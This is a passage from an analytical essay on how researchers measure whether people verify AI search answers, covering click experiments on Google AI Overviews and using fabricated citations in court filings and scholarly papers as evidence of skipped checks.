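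Participants rated their trust in AI-generated information before the experiment began, so the experiment could not have affected their ratings, as it could in studies that asked afterwards. When overviews were visible, people with high trust made about 0.1 fewer clicks per search than everyone else. Hiding the overviews almost closed that gap, though the change could be due to chance.

The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, where they averaged 0.36 outbound clicks per search. Many dropped out or installed other software to get around the redirect. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than most people would, so Agarwal and Sen treat this comparison as exploratory.

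### What randomisation settles

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found a similar difference in observational data. Pew analysed browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025, when 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Their combined click rate on those pages was therefore 9%, which is 40% lower than the 15% on pages without a summary and close to Agarwal and Sen's 38% fall.

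The overall rates are much further apart. Without a summary, Pew's panellists clicked a result on 15% of page visits, while Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked after about half of their searches. Some of this gap may arise because Agarwal and Sen studied active desktop users, but Pew's method may also have missed clicks. Pew ran each search again in April and counted a click only if the person's next page matched a link on the new results page. If a site had dropped off the results by then, Pew would have recorded a click on it as browsing elsewhere.

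People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, so anyone who switched to a document on their computer to check the summary would have been counted as ending the session.

The panellists may have clicked less because of the questions they asked. Searches that begin with words such as "who" or "when" often have short answers, and 60% of them produced a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same browsing data, adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The differences in clicking and ending sessions remained. But people were more likely to end a session after a question even when there was no summary, so the kind of search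 also matters. Chapekis and colleagues say that their data cannot support causal claims.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment allows a simple comparison to be checked against a randomised one. Among people who used Google as usual, searches with an overview had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, and the share with no click was 22 percentage points higher. In the randomised comparison, these differences were 38% and 18 points. The simple comparison was therefore almost right about clicks but somewhat overstated the rise in searches with none. Nobody could have known this without the experiment, and it may not hold for other products.

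Observational studies disagree on whether people search and browse more or less after they start using chatbots. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans visited more websites after they started, and that their use of traditional search rose briefly. London Business School's *How Gen AI is changing online consumer behaviour* describes research that found sizeable falls in both searching and the number of websites people browsed. People may choose to start using a chatbot when they change jobs or begin a course, which would also change how they browse.

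### When a click is a check

A search log records a visit to a website the same way whether the person went there to get an answer or to check one. Before AI summaries, people often clicked to get the answer. Someone who wanted to know when a museum closed would open its website, unless the text under the link gave the time. Now the same person can read "5 p.m." in an AI summary above the results and then open the website to check it.

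In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose overviews were hidden made about 61 site visits for every 100 searches that triggered an overview. Those visits were spread over about 46 searches. At the first visit in each search, the person was probably still looking for an answer. The other 15 or so visits came later, so the person could have been checking what they had already found.

People who saw the overviews made only 38 visits, but any of these could have been a check on the overview. If two-thirds were, that would be about 25 checks, more than the 15 possible checks without overviews. If only a quarter were, that would be about 10, and checking may have fallen. The 38% drop in clicks is therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in checking.

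Three details of a page visit help distinguish checking an AI answer from looking for more information: whether the person had already seen the answer, whether the answer cites the page, and whether the page covers the same claim, such as a museum's 5 p.m. closing time on Sundays.

| What the person does next | Most likely purpose | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a result after two seconds | Seeking the answer, without having read the overview | A test, if the closing time was the only thing they needed to read |
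| Opens the museum's opening hours after 20 seconds | Testing the answer | Looking for holiday hours |
| Opens a source that the overview cites | Testing whether the source supports it | Wanting more detail |
| Searches for the Sunday closing time again | Testing the answer | Trying again because the overview was unclear |
| Buys a ticket on the museum's website | Acting on the answer | A test as well, if the page shows the hours |
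| Searches for restaurants nearby | Moving on to a new topic | Nothing to do with the museum |

The order of events is the most useful of these details, because people can't check an answer before they see it. Even an overview on the screen may go unread. In a survey of American adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 30% said they never read AI search summaries and 10% weren't sure. People who ignore an overview and open no links have not accepted its answer unchecked. Timing also helps show whether someone read the overview, since the typical summary in Pew's 2025 study was 67 words long, which takes about 16 seconds to read in full.

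Opening a cited source is more ambiguous evidence of checking. The cited page can show that the overview misreported it, but it may not reveal a mistake that the overview copied from it. An uncited page is a more independent test, but a person who opens one may have skipped the overview instead of checking it. Links may also reassure people who never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports a large experiment in which citations increased trust in AI search results even when the citations were wrong.

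Even people who visit a page about the same claim may be looking for agreement. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) studied AI help with online searches. Some search results answered a question only "yes" or only "no", and 96.9% of participants' first clicks on such results went to a "yes". The researchers had skewed the results pages, so this figure partly reflects which results were available.

These distinctions would have changed the interpretation of an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on its own website, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. Between October and November 2024, 37,561 readers searched the newspaper's archive. Some, chosen at random, saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the usual results. The researchers recorded each reader's next action after a search, and the table shows how the AI answer changed it.

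| Next action after a search | Change with an AI answer |
|---|---|
| Opens an article from the usual results | 21 percentage points lower |
| Opens an article cited in the AI answer | 14 points higher |
| Searches again | 11 points higher |
| Browses elsewhere on the site | 5 points lower |
| Ends the session | About the same, at 21% of searches |

Counting only clicks on the usual results shows a steep fall in possible checks. Including clicks on cited articles removes two-thirds of that fall, and including the extra searches could more than make up the rest. But a reader who searches again may be testing the answer, rewording the question or asking about something else. Lee and colleagues say that readers may click for detail or to verify, and that those who don't click may be satisfied or disengaged.

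Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often. They opened 18% fewer articles per search but 6% more in total, so the direction of the change depends on whether researchers count articles per search or per reader.

Researchers could identify checks by having two people classify a random sample of visits using the search, the AI answer and the page opened. They could also ask some users right afterwards why they opened the page. Watching people as they search gives more detail but takes far more work. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a study by the newsletter Growth Memo in which 69 people thought aloud during eight searches, and analysts reviewed the recordings frame by frame. The article reports that 18% of users opened a second source for validation, but also that users did so in 38% of sessions with an AI overview. If everyone had about the same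 number of sessions, the two figures can't both be right, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often people check.

People can also check an overview without clicking, by comparing it with the lines of text under the other results. A record of scrolling might show that those results were on the screen.

### Fewer visits and better answers

People can visit fewer sites and still make better decisions. In *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 1,500 Americans to use ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks according to set criteria. Participants could also visit other websites. The ChatGPT users were faster and chose correctly more often.

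*How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, a summary by NIM, the German research institute where three of the four authors work, reports that 12% of ChatGPT users visited external websites, compared with 73% of Google users. On the theme-park task, 59% of ChatGPT users and 39% of Google users chose correctly.

NIM infers from the missing visits that ChatGPT users trusted its recommendations without verifying them. That may be true of many of them, but the comparison with Google doesn't show it. Most Google users had to open websites to learn about the theme parks at all, so their 73% doesn't measure checking. ChatGPT users could also have checked its answer against what they already knew.

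The results also don't show that ChatGPT users checked enough. With three options, guessing would give 33% right answers, so Google users did only slightly better than chance on the theme parks, which makes them a weak comparison. Among ChatGPT users, 41% still chose the wrong park, and some of them might have caught the mistake by opening another site. Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment showed that an AI tool can do as well as a search engine on routine questions and much worse on those the model gets wrong.

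*Can You Tell Me?* seems to show the opposite. Participants who viewed search results answered correctly in 62% of cases, compared with 40% for those who didn't. But participants chose whether to look, and those who did may have been more motivated or better at searching. Kaiser and colleagues assigned the tool at random, so their result is better evidence about what happens when people switch from Google to ChatGPT, at least for choices like these.

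Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* reports a similar contrast in ordinary browsing. In research from Bocconi University, ChatGPT sent people to outside websites in 5.2% of sessions, compared with 31.1% for Google searches. Some ChatGPT users may reach websites another way. Gholami and colleagues found that most chatbot use happened alongside traditional search, and someone who checks ChatGPT's answer by searching Google in another tab would not count as a visitor from ChatGPT.

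### Who agrees to be tracked

Tracking studies leave out people who refuse to be tracked, and those people may check more than average if they are also wary of AI. Agarwal and Sen also required participants to use Chrome as their only browser and to have a history showing at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites and 10 active days in the previous 20 days. These rules excluded people who had a browser just for paid surveys, but also light users and anyone who compares answers across browsers.

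Pew's panel is more representative because its recruiters sampled home addresses, but members still had to agree to install tracking software. Researchers can ask everyone they invite, including those who refuse tracking, the same few questions about how they check answers, then use the responses to weight the results. They would have to pay people who contribute no browsing data, and weighting cannot correct for differences that the questions miss.

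The *Washington Post* experiment did not depend on people volunteering to install anything, but the newspaper could track only what readers did on its own site. It could not tell whether a reader had checked an AI answer against another newspaper.

People who know they are being recorded may look things up more diligently, or avoid searching for anything embarrassing. Agarwal and Sen's participants seldom noticed that overviews were missing, but they all knew about the extension. Because both groups had it, knowing about it probably affected how much everyone clicked more than it affected the difference between the groups. But a company that wants to know how often people check needs an accurate measure of how much they click overall.

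Researchers could use browser history to measure how being tracked changes people's behavior. Agarwal and Sen's extension read the previous 20 days of history to decide who qualified, and people had made most of those visits before they heard of the study. Researchers could compare how many sites each person opened per search before and after installing the extension. However, participants would give up more privacy, and a history lists the pages someone visited but not what was on the results page. Researchers could instead discard the first week, when people are most aware of the tracking, but in a two-week study that halves the data.

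### What the tracker cannot see

A browser extension on a laptop doesn't record checks people make on their phones. Agarwal and Sen asked participants afterwards whether they had moved any browsing to another browser or device, and found no meaningful difference between the two main groups. This supports their comparison of the groups, but the total number of checks remains unknown. Tracking phones too would cost more and probably put off some volunteers, making the sample less representative. Surveying a random sample, as with chat logs, is cheaper, but the questions may prompt people to check next time.

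Readers who use more than one device can also end up in both groups. *The Washington Post* assigned readers using cookies, small files that identify a browser, so a reader with a phone and a laptop could see AI answers on one and not on the other. This would tend to make the effect of AI answers look smaller. Requiring people to log in would solve this but exclude readers without an account.

Privacy limits how well researchers can tell which page visits are checks. To know whether a visit tested a claim, they need the search, the answer and the page, which together can reveal an illness or a debt. Software on the participant's device could compare the answer with the page and send only a label, such as "same claim, contradicted". Researchers could then no longer correct mislabelled visits, so they would need a smaller group of participants willing to share the full text. Letting people block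 medical and banking sites is simpler, but the data would then omit checks on some of the most consequential answers.

Google also changes its results pages while researchers are studying them. Overviews appeared on 18% of searches in Pew's data from March 2025 and 42% in Agarwal and Sen's from early 2026. The samples differ, so this is only a rough sign of growth, but a company that saw clicks fall over that period could easily attribute the drop to its users' behavior rather than to Google's changes. Random assignment keeps such changes from biasing the comparison, provided that both groups see each change at the same time. The share of *Washington Post* readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, so Lee and colleagues based their significance tests on comparisons among readers who first searched on the same day.

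Researchers should also save each results page as the person saw it, which avoids Pew's problem of matching March clicks to April pages. Saving the pages takes storage and careful handling of personal data, and someone has to repair the extension whenever Google changes its layout.

The most serious gap in these field studies is that they didn't establish which AI answers were right. Without that, researchers can't tell whether people skipped checks on answers that needed them. Experts could grade a random sample of saved answers without knowing what each person did next. At ten minutes an answer, grading 1,000 would take about 167 hours. If 5% were wrong, the sample would contain only 50 wrong answers, and the click rate estimated from them could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. A sample that size would reveal a large difference in click rates between right and wrong answers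 but miss a modest one.

An extension that can remove an overview could also insert errors into one, giving researchers as many wrong answers as they wanted. But people would see those errors while making real decisions about medicines or money. Researchers could find more wrong answers more safely by grading extra searches on the subjects where overviews are least reliable, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of searches. They would need a first round of grading to identify those subjects.

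## Using fabricated citations as evidence of skipped checks

Field studies of AI search seldom establish which answers were wrong, because an expert has to judge each one. A citation to a work that doesn't exist is much easier to identify. Language models sometimes fabricate such citations, with plausible titles and authors, and people leave them in documents they file or publish.

A fabricated citation in a finished document shows that no effective check was made. Anyone who tries to open the cited work will find that it doesn't exist, so either nobody tried, a check failed, or somebody found the problem and left it in. The document also shows that someone used the citation, and researchers don't have to plant the error themselves.

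A fabricated citation is evidence of a skipped check only for that citation. If one of a paper's 50 references is fabricated, an author who opens 45 of them at random still has a one-in-ten chance of missing it.

### What lawyers did before filing

Court decisions sometimes describe how a fabricated citation got into a court filing. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of such decisions, summarises *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When their opponents and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking a model for the full text of a decision doesn't test whether the decision exists, though it may feel like opening the source.

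The judge attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded the fake opinion's full text, so for a few days a lawyer who looked up the case might have found it.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026) said he put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. A log of his work might have shown three checks, even though 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

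It is hard to see skipping the checks as a sensible way for the lawyer to save effort. Opening all 60 cases would have taken three hours, at three minutes each. Because he kept filing false citations after warnings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal involving 23 fake citations. The lawyer filed many of them after learning of the problem, and argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. That figure is weak evidence of whether the lawyer checked them, because a lawyer who checked nothing would also reach 90% if the model got 90% of its citations right.

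### Counting court cases

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, though he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He had counted about 712 cases by late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

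The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. But those four figures add up to 1,390, while the total grew by about 1,620 over roughly the same period, probably because he also found about 230 older decisions late. He may still find more from recent quarters, which would make the fall smaller.

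The count also varies by source. According to the UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. All three can include a case only if someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it.

Many of the errors involve works that exist. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that, of 3,609 documented errors, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations.

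Some collections also include cases in which nobody established that AI was involved. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that his figures do not show which groups make more errors. National Magazine reports that Canadian courts flagged 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, but found or presumed that AI was responsible in only 102 of those decisions.

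### Fabricated works and garbled references

A faulty reference is strong evidence of a missing check only if the work does not exist. Other faults are more ambiguous.

| What is wrong | What someone who looked it up would find | What the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Nothing | Nobody made an effective check. |
| The title is real but all the authors are wrong | A work by other people | Nobody corrected the names against the source. |
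| The year or page number is wrong | The right work | Very little, because people mistype details of works they have read. |
| The quotation is invented | The right work without those words | Nobody confirmed the quotation, but someone may have opened the source. |

Audits differ in what they count as a fabricated citation. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. One of the 30 combined a real title with entirely wrong authors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) would not have counted it in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, because they looked only for titles that don't exist.

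Zhao and colleagues searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match, so the researchers counted only failures above the rate from before language models became common. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, where authors post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for the social sciences. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers estimate that four such collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, but their method does not identify which references are fabricated.

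*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares Zhao's estimate with a much lower count from an audit by Topaz and colleagues for *The Lancet*. Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many, 8,140, for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

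Much of the gap may arise because Topaz's team checked only references with a paper identifier (a DOI or PubMed number), so they would have missed fabricated references without one. Zhao's excess could also include some real works that are missing from the databases. Both audits still found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

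Topaz's team also examined 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that software flagged 1,135 references, and two experts confirmed that 85.8% of a random sample of 400 were fictitious. If that rate holds for all 1,135, about 970 were fabricated. Over a third of the flagged references were in 27 papers, so a few authors can have a large effect on the total.

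These audits don't prove that a model wrote any particular fabricated reference. Other possible causes include deliberate manipulation and paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research for sale.

Peer reviewers also miss fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero found in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Each paper had three to five reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

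People need to confirm the references that software flags as faulty, because the false alarm rate can be high. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At the same error rates, if only one reference in 100 were faulty, about one in 50 of the references it flagged would be faulty.

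### From a count to a rate

None of these counts measures how often people skip checks. Suppose auditors examine every citation in a sample of court filings and find a fabricated one in 1% of the filings. Suppose also that people drafted 40% of the filings with AI and 10% of those drafts contained a fabricated citation. The affected drafts then make up 4% of all filings. If all the fabrications came from AI, 1% ÷ 4% = 25% of the affected drafts were filed uncorrected.

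The general formula is

uncorrected share = F / (u × h)

where F is the share of filings that contain a fabricated citation, u is the share drafted with AI, and h is the share of AI drafts that contained one to begin with. The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| | Drafted with AI | AI drafts with a fabrication | Filings in which auditors find one | Affected filings that auditors find | Affected drafts left uncorrected |
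|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 40% | 10% | 1% | All | 25% |
| **Auditors miss half** | 40% | 10% | 1% | Half | 50% |
| **Better models, same count** | 40% | 5% | 1% | All | 50% |
| **Better models, lower count** | 40% | 2% | 0.2% | All | 25% |
| **More AI use** | 80% | 10% | 2% | All | 25% |

In the last two rows, people correct the same share of affected drafts, but the count falls by four-fifths in one and doubles in the other. Charlotin's quarterly numbers could therefore have fallen because models improved, without any change in how carefully lawyers check.

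Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. If arXiv authors took 5% of their references from a model, which is only a guess, the 0.39% excess would mean that they left between 9% and 39% of the fabricated ones uncorrected.

Newer models may fabricate far fewer citations. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that they almost never cited nonexistent works in an analysis published as a blog post without peer review. Topaz cautioned that fabricated references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Papers can also take months to publish, so an audit of journals may reflect models that authors have since stopped using.

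Even if the 25% figure were accurate, it would not quite equal the rate of skipped checks. Some people may have checked and missed the problem, and a draft would still count as uncorrected if someone had removed five of its six fabricated citations.

Zhao and colleagues got closer to an observed rate by comparing 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references with the versions later published in journals. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the journal versions. With both versions, they didn't need to guess how many fabrications there were to catch. But the figure covers only checks made after the preprint was posted. It also leaves out papers that no journal published, some of which editors may have rejected because of their references.

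### What a rising number of incidents can show

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for missing checks in a wider range of cases. They used three language models with identical instructions to classify 1,339 records from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI. Based on each record's title and description, all three models labeled 147 incidents (11%) as involving overreliance, such as trusting AI without adequate verification or oversight. The records cover all kinds of AI, not just language models.

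One of the researchers labelled 100 of the records without seeing the models' answers. The published results imply that the researcher and the models each marked 37 as overreliance, but agreed on only 26 of them. (The paper says that half of the sample came from records the models had marked, which should have given 50, not 37.)

If those 37 marked and 63 unmarked records were representative, about 103 of the 147 marked records were correct and the models missed about 208 others. The total would then be about 310, more than twice the published number. This estimate is rough, but it shows that a moderate rate of disagreement can greatly change the count when most records are unmarked.

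The yearly number of marked incidents has increased as AI has spread, while Ibrahim and colleagues describe the marked incidents' share of all incidents as "sustained". One would expect the number to rise if more people used AI, even if they checked its answers as often as before. It could also rise because journalists reported more incidents or described them in more detail.

Using the share of incidents that involve overreliance, instead of the count, removes some of these problems, but the share also changes when reports of other incidents rise or fall. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents in one year involve overreliance. The next year AI use doubles, which would give 40 of 200, but people also report 100 extra deepfake scams, which the models were instructed not to count as overreliance. The count has doubled and the share has fallen from 20% to 13%, even though people check answers as carefully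 as before. Ibrahim and colleagues use their labels only to describe trends, and say that stronger claims would need more human raters and a larger validation sample.

### Errors that leave no missing work

A fabricated citation that someone catches before filing usually leaves no public trace. Court databases therefore record failures to check but not successful checks, so they can't show whether successful checks are becoming more common.

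Counts of fabricated citations leave out many errors about real sources. UNC Law Library cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. If models stopped inventing cases but kept misdescribing real ones, the number of fabricated citations could fall to zero while lawyers kept filing unchecked errors. To find those errors, an auditor would have to read each source and decide whether it supported the claim, which takes much longer than discovering that a case doesn't exist.

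Most private decisions leave no document to audit. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and the couple who couldn't board their flight because they had no ESTA didn't publish a list of sources that anyone could check.
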